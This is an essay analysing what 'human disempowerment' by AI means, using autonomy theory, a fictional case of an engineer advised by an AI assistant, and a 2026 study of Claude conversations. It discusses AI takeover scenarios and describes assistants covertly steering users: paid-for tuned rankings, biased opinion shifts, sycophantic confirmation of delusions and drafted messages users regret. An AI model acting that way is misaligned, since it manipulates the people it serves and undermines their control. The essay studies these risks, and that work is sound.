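# Agency, control, influence, relevance and welfare in human-AI relations

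## Five different losses behind the word disempowerment

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means people's loss of power, either to AI systems or to firms and governments that run on them. Some authors apply the term to a single person who lets a chatbot make her decisions, and others to humanity as a whole, with extinction as the extreme case. Two people who agree that AI will disempower humanity may therefore expect very different outcomes.

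In April 2024, Leong (2024) shared the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* in an Effective Altruism Forum post of the same name. The paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, where disempowerment is any condition in which humanity has lost for good the ability to determine its own future. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied that this definition was too vague because it covers two very different worlds. In one, humans get less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, AI systems keep humans poor and oppressed forever. Barnett thought the first world acceptable and roughly what to expect, and the second much worse and less likely. He accused the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a broad claim that is easy to defend,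 then drawing a conclusion that only a narrower and harder claim would support.

Dung granted that he could have been clearer and said he had meant the oppressive world ("mainly, perpetual oppression or extinction"). He thought the ambiguity affected only one of his premises, that AI systems with the wrong goals will try to disempower humanity because doing so helps with so many goals. He accepted that someone who expects AI systems to compromise with people should think the comfortable world much more likely than the oppressive one. Barnett does expect compromise, because he thinks war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade does, whatever their values. Another commenter, Wei Dai, was not persuaded. He wrote that economists have not settled why wars happen, and that one could start simply because the AI side put its chance of winning at 99% while the humans put theirs at 50%.

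Barnett had a point about Dung's definition, which covers who determines the future but not how people live. A humanity that AI systems kept in comfort would count as disempowered under it. But Barnett's description of a comfortable world is also incomplete, because humans with 1% of world income might still write every law, or none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one version of such a world, in which numerous, prosperous people have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and lists it among the possible catastrophes.

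### How the losses might come about

Dung has in mind a takeover by AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. For instance, an agent asked to fix a fault in a program might search the code, write a repair, test it and try again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines agents by their ability to act in the world with limited human oversight.

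Aligning such a system means getting it to pursue what people want. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the safety report's description of a misaligned system as one with goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Those three may want different things, so a system can serve one and fail another. In the usual takeover story, misaligned agents seize power fairly suddenly and against people's will.

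*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to disempowerment that doesn't require any AI system to plot. Firms, governments and audiences replace people with AI wherever it does better, and institutions that no longer depend on people drift away from what people want. The paper extends the word "alignment" to institutions, using "societal alignment" to mean the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state produces what people want. Societal alignment could decline even if every AI system did as its owner asked.

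### Agency, influence, control, relevance and welfare

Whether power goes suddenly or slowly, there remains the matter of what people would lose.

Agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims and act on them. A woman of sixty who decides to learn the cello, finds a teacher and practises is exercising agency, however badly she plays. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, defines it more broadly, as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. On that definition, agency depends partly on how the world responds. The narrower sense is more useful for describing a dissident who keeps writing to officials who throw his letters away unread, because he still has agency even though his letters have no effect. Autonomy, a related idea, is the condition in which people govern their own decisions or lives, and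 theories differ on what this requires.

Influence is how much people's actions change what happens, whether or not they want the change. A driver who brakes hard on a busy motorway may delay hundreds of cars, and so influence the traffic, without gaining anything from it.

Control is influence that reliably moves a system toward what people want and lets them correct it when it errs. A cook controls the taste of a soup by tasting it, adding salt and tasting it again. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that even long discussions of losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals that aren't certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Their definition makes choosing goals part of control. The definition above leaves that choice to agency, so that one can ask separately whether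 people get what they want and whether their wants are their own. Chin and colleagues also distinguish control of AI systems from control of the things people care about, such as the food supply. People might control the food supply without directly controlling the AI, and AI might disrupt the food supply without gaining control of anything.

Control requires influence, but not the reverse. This is the only link among the five that follows from the definitions alone. People who get what they want do not control the outcome if their actions make no difference to it. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway.

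Dahl also gives an example of the reverse. Whenever a father asks his son to stay home on Saturday and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would otherwise have stayed home. The chance that he stays is 1 if his father keeps quiet and 0 if his father asks. The father has as much influence over whether his son stays as anyone could have, but his request has the opposite effect from the one he wants.

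In an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Philip Pettit applies the distinction between influence and control to democracy. A man waving his arms in the road will distract drivers and change how they drive, but he cannot direct them unless they take him for a police officer. Voters can be in the same position when politicians react to them without moving toward what the voters want.

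A board of directors that could dismiss the manager is still in control, even if it has never had to do so. The influence that control requires depends on what would change if people acted, so a year in which they don't intervene doesn't prove that they have lost it.

Relevance is the degree to which others (firms, states, AI systems) would lose something if people withdrew their work or cooperation. If a bakery's only night-shift baker stays home, the shop has no bread in the morning. Her relevance gives her leverage, or bargaining power, so she can ask for a raise and threaten to leave. People can also have influence without relevance, as a vandal does when he damages a bus shelter, since the bus company would lose nothing if he stopped.

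Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. A retired man with good health, old friends and a garden may be doing very well, though no employer needs him and his vote has never decided an election. A loss of welfare is not, strictly speaking, a loss of power, but it belongs on the list because it is often what people fear when they talk about disempowerment, as Dung's reply to Barnett shows.

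Published definitions of disempowerment do not follow these distinctions. For Kulveit and colleagues, disempowered people are those "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is mostly a loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies single conversations with an AI assistant and defines people as "situationally" disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs or their actions do not fit their values. If someone asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and sends it although it misstates what they think, they are disempowered on this definition, even though they could have written an accurate comment themselves. Conversely, people with true beliefs who act on their own values count as empowered even if their actions have no influence on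 the world around them, which is close to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Adam Bales, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, instead divides disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Surveys also group different losses together. One of the risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, is "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its description covers delegated decisions, reduced control, feelings of disempowerment, the inability to shape a fulfilling life and mental enfeeblement. One expert who commented on it worried that people would stop thinking critically while the owners of two AI companies gained influence. Another expected society to lose control of millions of interacting AI agents. Even if both rated the risk as serious, they would be worried about largely different things.

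### Four questions that make a claim definite

A claim of disempowerment becomes definite once it specifies who has lost something, which of the five they have lost, which matters the loss concerns, and what the situation is being compared with.

Disempowerment may happen to a person, a group or humanity. If everyone hands their decisions to tools from two companies, most people lose influence and the companies' owners gain it. That may be alarming, but humanity has not yet lost influence, since the owners are human. Chin and colleagues likewise note that one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it.

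Dahl thought that saying A has power over B was not very interesting or informative without specifying the base of that power, the means of using it, its amount and its scope (what A can get B to do). The political scientist David Baldwin pressed the point about scope in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Nuclear weapons may deter an attack on a country, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. He argued that this is because politics has no equivalent of money that can convert power in one matter into power in any other. Losses of power can also be limited to particular matters. Someone who no longer has any say over the terms of her mortgage may have as much say as ever over where her children go to school, and there is no obvious way to add the two into a single quantity of "human power".

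How well off people are in Barnett's comfortable world depends on the baseline. They may be richer than anyone alive today, yet have almost nothing compared with AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues, discussing a similar future, compare it with what could have been. They argue that even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would have lost enormous potential because it could no longer direct economic resources to the ends it chose. Barnett could agree with them on every fact about such a world and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

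Forecasts should also make clear whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore distinguishes two quantities. $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. (The paper calls this "agency", another example of shifting vocabulary.) $Q$ is a conditional probability that people avoid permanent loss, so the probability of permanent loss is $1 - Q$. A society that had temporarily delegated most decisions could have a low $H$ and a high $Q$.

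### One sentence, five claims

Take the sentence "AI is disempowering office workers". It gives a rough answer to "whose" and no answer to the other three questions. Suppose that it concerns the claims handlers at a large insurance company, that the matter is their work (or, for welfare, their lives), and that the comparison is with the years before the company brought in AI agents. It could then mean any of these:

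- The handlers have become less able to reach a judgment of their own about a claim and act on it (agency).
- What the handlers do makes less difference to which claims the company pays (influence).
- The handlers are less able to steer the claims process toward the results they want, or to put its mistakes right (control).
- The company would lose less if the handlers stopped work (relevance).
- The handlers' lives are going worse (welfare).

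Suppose the agents settle nine claims in ten, and a generous union agreement keeps everyone on full pay for a three-day week. The handlers have lost most of their relevance, but they may be happier than ever and may judge the remaining claims as well as they ever did. At another company, the rules might require a handler's signature on every payment, and the handlers might have got into the habit of signing whatever the software recommends. A strike there would stop payments at once, so the handlers are still relevant, but they are losing their agency. At a third, the handlers' objections might delay hundreds of payments without ever getting a wrong refusal reversed, so they have influence but no control. Every combination is possible except control without any influence.

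Evidence for one of these claims may therefore not support the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on work published before December 2025, treats labour markets and human autonomy as separate risks. It reports no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. These findings concern the relevance of those workers, though demand for labour is only a rough measure of it. On autonomy, the report describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. Both effects concern agency. Neither result is evidence that office workers have lost control of anything, or that their lives are going worse.

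## Judging whether a decision made with AI is still the person's own

A loss of agency can be hard to see from outside, because someone who follows an AI assistant's advice may send the same email as someone who makes up her own mind. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a decision a person's own, and each of their theories of personal autonomy states a condition that can serve as a test. Someone whose agency is intact can still make a decision that isn't autonomous, for instance because a salesman has tricked her.

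Suppose Ruth, a structural engineer, has two job offers. A large consultancy in the city offers £61,000 a year, and a small firm in her home town offers £52,000 for a four-day week. She describes both to an AI assistant. It ranks the consultancy first, presents the choice as one between growth and comfort, and drafts an acceptance letter. Ruth reads the letter, changes one sentence and sends it.

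Nothing is obviously wrong here. The ranking reflects what Ruth said she wanted, she can explain why she prefers the consultancy, and she could have decided without help. Still, "money against time" would have described the choice as accurately as "growth against comfort", and might have led her to the other job. Four changes make the case harder:

- **Tuned ranking.** The consultancy pays the assistant's maker to favour its jobs, and Ruth doesn't know.
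- **Unexplained advice.** The ranking is honest and Ruth agrees with it, but she couldn't say why the consultancy suits her better.
- **Lost skill.** Ruth has followed the assistant on every important choice for ten years and can no longer weigh two options by herself.
- **No practical refusal.** Engineering firms now deal with applicants only through assistants, so Ruth could avoid using one only by leaving her profession.

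### What each theory requires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, separated people's desires from their desires about those desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. On this test, a decision is a person's own if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to act on. An addict who takes a drug while wishing his craving didn't move him fails, but one who doesn't object to his craving passes, even if he couldn't resist it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but the idea became a leading theory of autonomy, and he later required people to identify with the desire wholeheartedly. Ruth passes the test if she wants her ambition, rather than her liking for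 free Fridays, to decide the matter.

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) gives a similar account of autonomy. He requires that people be able to reflect on their desires and accept or change them, and that this reflection be independent, which rules out manipulation by others.

John Christman looks at how the desire arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives the later version of his condition, which says that a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on the process that led to it. Feeling alienated means either judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with a negative emotion. The person must also be competent to reflect. Ruth needn't have examined where her ambition came from, because the condition concerns how she would react if she did.

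According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), other theories, known as reasons-responsive accounts, require that a person's motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. One can test this by asking whether Ruth would have turned down the consultancy if it had been about to close its bridge department. A less demanding version requires only that she can assess her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them. Someone who reasons well from false information satisfies this version but may fail the stricter one.

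Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), sets three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to plan it, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a woman on a desert island who is hunted by a wild animal. She may reason perfectly and wholeheartedly want to survive, but she isn't autonomous, because her circumstances leave her almost no choices.

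Relational theories hold that autonomy depends on a person's relationships and social position. Some claim only that these help or hinder the person's ability to reflect, while others make them part of the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana thinks people are autonomous when they have actual power and authority over the matters most important to their lives, whatever they feel about their situation. On her view, a contented serf is not autonomous, because his lord controls his daily life. Andrea Westlund thinks autonomous people must be disposed to hold themselves answerable to other people's criticism. Catriona Mackenzie, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) with Natalie Stoljar, thinks autonomy has three dimensions: having real opportunities (self-determination), having the skills to use them (self-governance), and regarding oneself as entitled to decide (self-authorization).

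None of these philosophers had Ruth's assistant in mind. The table applies their conditions to her case, and "hers" means that she passes.

| Test | Original case | Tuned ranking | Unexplained advice | Lost skill | No practical refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Independent reflection (Dworkin) | Hers | Not hers | Hers | Doubtful, as she may be unable to revise her desires | Hers |
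| History (Christman) | Hers | Not hers if learning of the payment would alienate her from her choice | Hers | Hers only if she can still reflect and would accept how she came to rely on the assistant | Hers unless her dependence would alienate her from her choice |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Hers | Not hers if the tuning hid reasons that would have changed her mind | Hers if a strong contrary reason would still have moved her | Hers only if the assistant counts as part of her reasoning | Hers |
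| Abilities, options and independence (Raz) | Hers | Not hers | Hers | Not hers if she can no longer plan | Doubtful, as she can choose a job but not how to choose it |
| Actual power over one's life (Oshana) | Hers | Doubtful, as one bad decision rarely costs someone power over her life | Hers | Doubtful | Not hers if the maker controls the terms on which she works |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Hers | Hers | Hers only if she can defend relying on the assistant | Hers only if she can defend relying on the assistant | Hers |

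The theories disagree partly because they assess different things. Frankfurt's test applies to a single decision, while Raz and Oshana are mainly concerned with whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of smokers who generally run their own lives but can't control their smoking. Ruth could likewise be an autonomous person who made one decision that wasn't her own. She could also make each decision competently but lack autonomy overall because someone else has narrowed her options.

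Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), an early attempt to apply this literature to AI policy, draws a related distinction between authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and motives are not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences, and agency means that people can act on them. Agency in this sense requires meaningful options, so it is wider than the capacity to form and pursue aims. The tuned ranking threatens Ruth's authenticity, and the lack of a practical way to refuse threatens her agency in Prunkl's sense.

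Prunkl objected that policy documents use "autonomy" to mean both freedom from manipulation and control over decisions. The European Commission's expert group had warned against manipulation and deception, while other guidelines stressed that humans should keep making the decisions. Rules that protect voters from manipulative advertising don't ensure that passengers can override a driverless car.

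### Manipulation and the limits of endorsement

The first row of the table contains no failures, which illustrates the main objection to endorsement theories. Philosophers usually make this objection with the example of a hypnotist who plants in someone both a desire and a wholehearted wish to act on it. She then fully meets Frankfurt's condition, yet the hypnotist seems to be running her life. The consultancy has used the tuned ranking to do something similar to Ruth by more ordinary means.

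*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses an experiment in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model designed to favor or oppose social media. They tended to adopt the model's slant, both in their writing and when the researchers later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it didn't. The experiment shows that people can sincerely state an opinion without knowing that software has influenced it, though one experiment on one topic doesn't show that their deeper values change this way.

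An endorsement theorist might reply that Ruth should examine her higher-order desires too, but the tuning may also have affected those. If each level of endorsement needs the approval of a higher one, the checking never ends. Frankfurt hints at another answer in a passage of his paper quoted in Pomona College course notes. He writes that people can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match between their will and their second-order volition is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". This seems to make the origin of the match relevant, but strict endorsement theories place no condition on where people's attitudes come from.

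Their reason is that nobody chooses all the sources of their values. Ruth may be ambitious because her father was. If her decisions are still her own despite his influence, it isn't obvious why a ranking should make them any less so. Philosophers known as incompatibilists accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that people don't govern themselves if causes outside their control fully determine their motives, and that mind control only makes this easier to notice. On that view, the tuned ranking is no worse for Ruth's autonomy than an upbringing that determined her motives just as fully. Anyone who thinks the ranking is worse needs a way to distinguish the two influences.

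Christman's test distinguishes the two influences by how Ruth would react to learning about them. She would probably be content to learn that she takes after her father, and furious to learn about the payment. Prunkl concludes from Christman's account that watching what users do can't establish whether a system manipulates them. Users also need a chance to reflect on their decisions and say whether they still endorse them. This is better than counting clicks, but it could miss the most thorough manipulation. Paul Benson made this objection long before AI assistants existed, with the example of a successful student who has so absorbed the fashion industry's standards that she feels worthless without "the right look". She might not have resisted those standards even if she had watched herself acquiring them. In the same way, after ten years of advice that puts salary first, Ruth might not mind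 learning about the payment.

Buijsman and colleagues therefore propose the further condition that a person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of changes in her values. Otherwise she can't judge whether a change fits the commitments by which she understands her life. They regard manipulation that changes her values without her being able to know it as worse than tricking her into acting against them. After a trick, she still has her old values and may recover once the system is gone, whereas a shift in her values takes away part of what she would need to notice the problem.

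In reasons-responsive theories, whether a decision is Ruth's own depends on whether it responds to reasons, not on how she would feel. An auditor could raise the home-town firm's offer by £10,000, or add that the consultancy expects sixty-hour weeks, and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, and Ruth just follows the ranking, her decision isn't responding to those reasons. Deciding what counts as a reason is difficult. Susan Wolf, who holds a strong version of the theory, describes JoJo, a tyrant's son raised to share his father's cruelty. She argues that he isn't free because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Critics reply that JoJo's cruelty may still be his own, and that Wolf has confused governing oneself with governing oneself well. An auditor who failed Ruth's decision because she ought to care more about leisure would make the same mistake.

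It is also unclear how much the consultancy's intentions should count. On some accounts manipulation must be intentional, while on others carelessness about the effects is enough. Suppose nobody paid for the bias, and the assistant favours large employers because its maker trained it on text full of their advertisements. Whether Ruth was independent in Raz's sense would then depend on which account of manipulation is right, though the bias might affect her choice just as it would if the consultancy had paid for it.

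Ruth could go wrong even with no bias in anyone's favour. Buijsman and colleagues discuss an example from Karlan's 2024 work on AI-supported decisions. A hiring manager who is committed to fairness uses AI to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she has acted against her own values without knowing it. Similarly, Ruth may have said that she wanted to live near her mother, but the assistant left this out of the ranking, so she can endorse her motive and still be mistaken about whether the job serves it.

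### Advice she can't explain and a skill she has lost

Few of the theories require Ruth to be able to explain her choice. People follow doctors' advice without understanding the pharmacology, and we still consider the treatment their own decision. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject the ideal of relying only on one's own thinking. They treat autonomy in forming beliefs as a matter of degree, with several typical features, including working things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason. Ruth did little of the working out herself, but she may have good reason to trust the assistant if it has a good record.

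Some people would go further and say that Ruth should defer to the assistant. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the argument from the "outside view", which means relying on broad patterns and expert opinion rather than one's own fallible impressions. Engineers use past failure rates in this way. If people who take the assistant's advice end up happier in their jobs than people who ignore it, then in following it she is responding to a reason. The argument works best where everyone agrees on what success means. Everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge is a failure, but a success rate for career advice has to be based on a particular measure, such as pay, satisfaction or years in the post, and Ruth may not care about that measure.

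Westlund's test distinguishes between two women who can say equally little about the jobs. When a friend questions her choice, the first answers for it by saying that the assistant's last three recommendations turned out well and that she would stop relying on it if they hadn't. The second says only that the assistant ranked the consultancy first. She resembles Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, a standard example in this literature, who tends not to form interests of her own and counts those she has as less important than her husband's. When such a person answers for herself at all, her answers come from whoever she defers to.

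People who make decisions with an AI assistant need to know when to doubt it, and Buijsman and colleagues argue that current systems make this difficult. People can see and feel that a shovel is damaged, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient hasn't held his breath throughout an MRI scan, which makes the image poor. AI systems seldom give comparable signs, so users have to rely on general claims about reliability. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings, for instance when a case is unlike the system's training data. An assistant advising on a four-day contract might warn the user that it was trained on few such contracts. The proposal is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that it still lacks empirical support.

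Losing a skill need not reduce a person's autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she produces better code with an assistant than she ever did alone. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. But most theories of autonomy treat the ability to weigh options against one's values as part of autonomy, so better results won't make up for losing that ability.

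One reply is that Ruth and her assistant should take the test together. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the philosopher Joel Anderson's comparison between autonomy and disability. On the social model of disability, what someone can do depends partly on buildings and technology, and the same may hold for the abilities that make up autonomy. An assistant that reminds Ruth of her priorities and lays out the options might then be like a ramp for a wheelchair user.

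John Fischer and Mark Ravizza add a condition that could limit this reply, although they were writing about moral responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains, they think people own the mechanism behind their actions only if they take responsibility for it, which involves accepting that others may fairly blame or praise them for what they do. Ruth could accept blame for decisions she makes with the assistant, but she would be accepting it for something that she can't inspect and that its maker can change overnight, whereas a ramp stays as it was built. Philosophers who understand freedom as the absence of domination would object to the maker's power over her even if the maker never used it.

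### Deference without a choice, and deference by choice

Doctors in the United States already face something close to the case in which Ruth can't practically refuse. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It draws on the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which may include painkillers for a pet. Doctors can decide that a score is wrong, but those who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers, and could then lose their licences or be prosecuted. A doctor who agrees with every score passes Frankfurt's test, but Raz and Oshana would also ask what would happen to her if she disagreed.

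People may adjust to such pressure until they no longer feel it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. If Ruth can't work without an assistant, she may come to believe that she never enjoyed making her own decisions. Because the process is unconscious, asking her whether she is content won't reveal it. This is a good reason to look at her circumstances as well as her state of mind, as relational theories do.

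Voluntary deference is a problem for those theories. Suppose Ruth could easily do without the assistant but, after careful thought, resolves to let it make all her big decisions, because she finds making them miserable and wants to get on with designing bridges. Oshana says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, Ruth seems to lack autonomy too, however carefully she reached her resolution.

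Christman objects that Oshana's theory rests on an unstated egalitarian ideal of how people should live. If people always lose their autonomy by choosing to live under someone else's direction, the word "autonomous" applies only to ways of life that the theorist approves of. Others worry that the theory invites paternalism, or that it is disrespectful to tell a competent adult that her considered way of life isn't her own. Defenders answer that one can judge that a person lacks autonomy without disrespecting her. Marilyn Friedman takes a middle position, on which a person's choice to be subservient can be autonomous if it reflects her deepest commitments, but she is less autonomous than someone who rejects subservience altogether. On this view, Ruth's resolution to defer would be her own, but she would be less autonomous than an engineer who goes on deciding for herself.

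Oshana is troubled that the wife's life follows her husband's will, but an assistant may not put Ruth in the same position. If it reliably applied priorities that Ruth had set and could change, it is hard to see whose will she would be serving other than her own. If its maker set the priorities, her position would be much closer to the wife's. On a relational account, the verdict on AI therefore depends on who controls the assistant, and we can't learn that from Ruth's contentment or the quality of the assistant's advice.

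Further examples probably won't settle the dispute between these theories. Khader (2020) observes that feminist philosophers have no shared intuitions about autonomy under oppression. A woman who believes on reflection that wives should be submissive strikes some of them as autonomous, while others would reject any theory on which she is. They would probably disagree about Ruth too.

Mackenzie's three dimensions make it possible to report the disagreement without resolving it. Ruth has less self-determination when she can't refuse the assistant, and less self-governance when she loses her skill. Her self-authorization could suffer even if her options and skills remained. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and the science behind him, and gradually loses confidence in her own judgement, although her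 reasoning is as good as ever. An assistant that politely corrected Ruth for ten years might have a similar effect. Mackenzie leaves open whether someone who does well on only one or two dimensions is autonomous, so her scheme can describe Ruth's situation more fully than a yes or no, but it can't always settle whether Ruth is autonomous.

### How an assistant might leave the decision with her

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people without AI may lose agency because their decisions are too complex for them, while people with AI may lose autonomy because someone else designs the choices they see. He proposes systems that ask useful questions and support open-ended inquiry, instead of nudging users towards a particular option as current designs tend to do. Instead of ranking the two jobs, such an assistant might ask Ruth what she would do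 with her Fridays. Answering would exercise the skill that ten years of rankings had weakened. But questions can steer people too, so the risk of manipulation would remain. A consultancy that could pay for a ranking could also pay to have the assistant ask Ruth whether she worries that her career has stalled.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest giving people and AI separate jobs, so that people don't just check the AI's work. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising her skill. Ruth could do the same by writing down her own ranking before she looks at the assistant's, so that she can learn from any disagreement.

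The acceptance letter raises a smaller version of the same problem, since Ruth's pressing "send" may not be enough to make the decision hers. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a user's final choice to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish the user's control over the action the AI carries out. The paper examines whether users can revise a direction they gave earlier and keep authority over how the system acts on it. If Ruth changes her mind halfway through the draft and the assistant goes on writing an acceptance, she can still leave the letter unsent, but that gives her less control than being able to redirect the assistant.

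An assistant could satisfy all of these proposals and still leave out something relational theorists care about. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has argued that personalised AI may turn political problems into private ones, which people then try to solve through self-improvement or prudence. Ruth's assistant might help her choose wisely between long hours and low pay without her ever asking why her profession offers only those two. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration* replies that politics always has a personal side, because people meet it in their own challenges and everyday decisions. Ruth does have to answer both firms, whatever she thinks of the profession, but her answer won't change what engineering firms offer, even if it is fully her own.

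## What studies of AI use show about individual agency

Ruth is fictional, but many people take decisions like hers to an AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, which came out in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to see whether such conversations might disempower users. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

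### Disempowerment within a single conversation

Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't one's own or acting against one's values. Their example of an action that doesn't fit the sender's values is the AI-drafted comment on clearing a forest. An assistant could also distort the sender's beliefs by leading her to think the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or it could distort her value judgments by pressuring her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should override protecting the environment.

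The definition concerns what happens to people in a given situation, not what they are capable of, and it excludes several things that others would call disempowerment. Diminished agency as such doesn't count, because someone can act very effectively on values that another person has manipulated her into holding. Deference doesn't count either, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults choose to give another person authority over them. Deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values. Sharma and colleagues treat lost skills the same way. Someone whose friends all move away is still empowered if she values lasting friendships and works at them.

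This is closer to autonomy than to agency, and it also requires accurate beliefs. The researchers chose it partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

### How often it might happen

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's. Every doctor could disempower patients, because doctors control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

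The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for instance, the assistant confirms a delusion. For value judgments, a severe rating means the user systematically hands moral questions to the assistant. For actions, it means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Researchers read only summaries of groups of conversations.

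The paper gives the exact severe rate only for reality distortion, so I took the other two severe rates below from Anthropic's summary of the research. I calculated the "moderate or severe" percentages from the paper's counts.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 7,200 conversations (0.48%) | 0.048% |
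| Value judgment | About 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 conversations (0.53%) | None found |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 conversations (0.88%) | 0.018% |

Delegated action is the rarest kind among severe cases, but the most common once moderate cases are included. Typically the assistant wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user seemed to send it unchanged. Some users came back to say they regretted it ("it wasn't me"). In cases of reality distortion, the assistant usually agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement. Outright fabrication was rare.

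The last column is probably too low, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant, and people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false. The potential rates could be too high or too low. The definition excludes deference, but the ratings partly count it, so a user who happily delegates many decisions could get a severe rating even if every resulting action fits her values. The classifier also makes mistakes. On a test set of 350 ratings from 50 conversations, it matched a human's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable, but severe cases are so rare that false alarms in one of every 2,000 conversations would account for most of the severe reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

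The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly to discuss her marriage.

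### Approval and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, whichever of the three kinds of distortion was involved. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they showed signs of having acted against their values.

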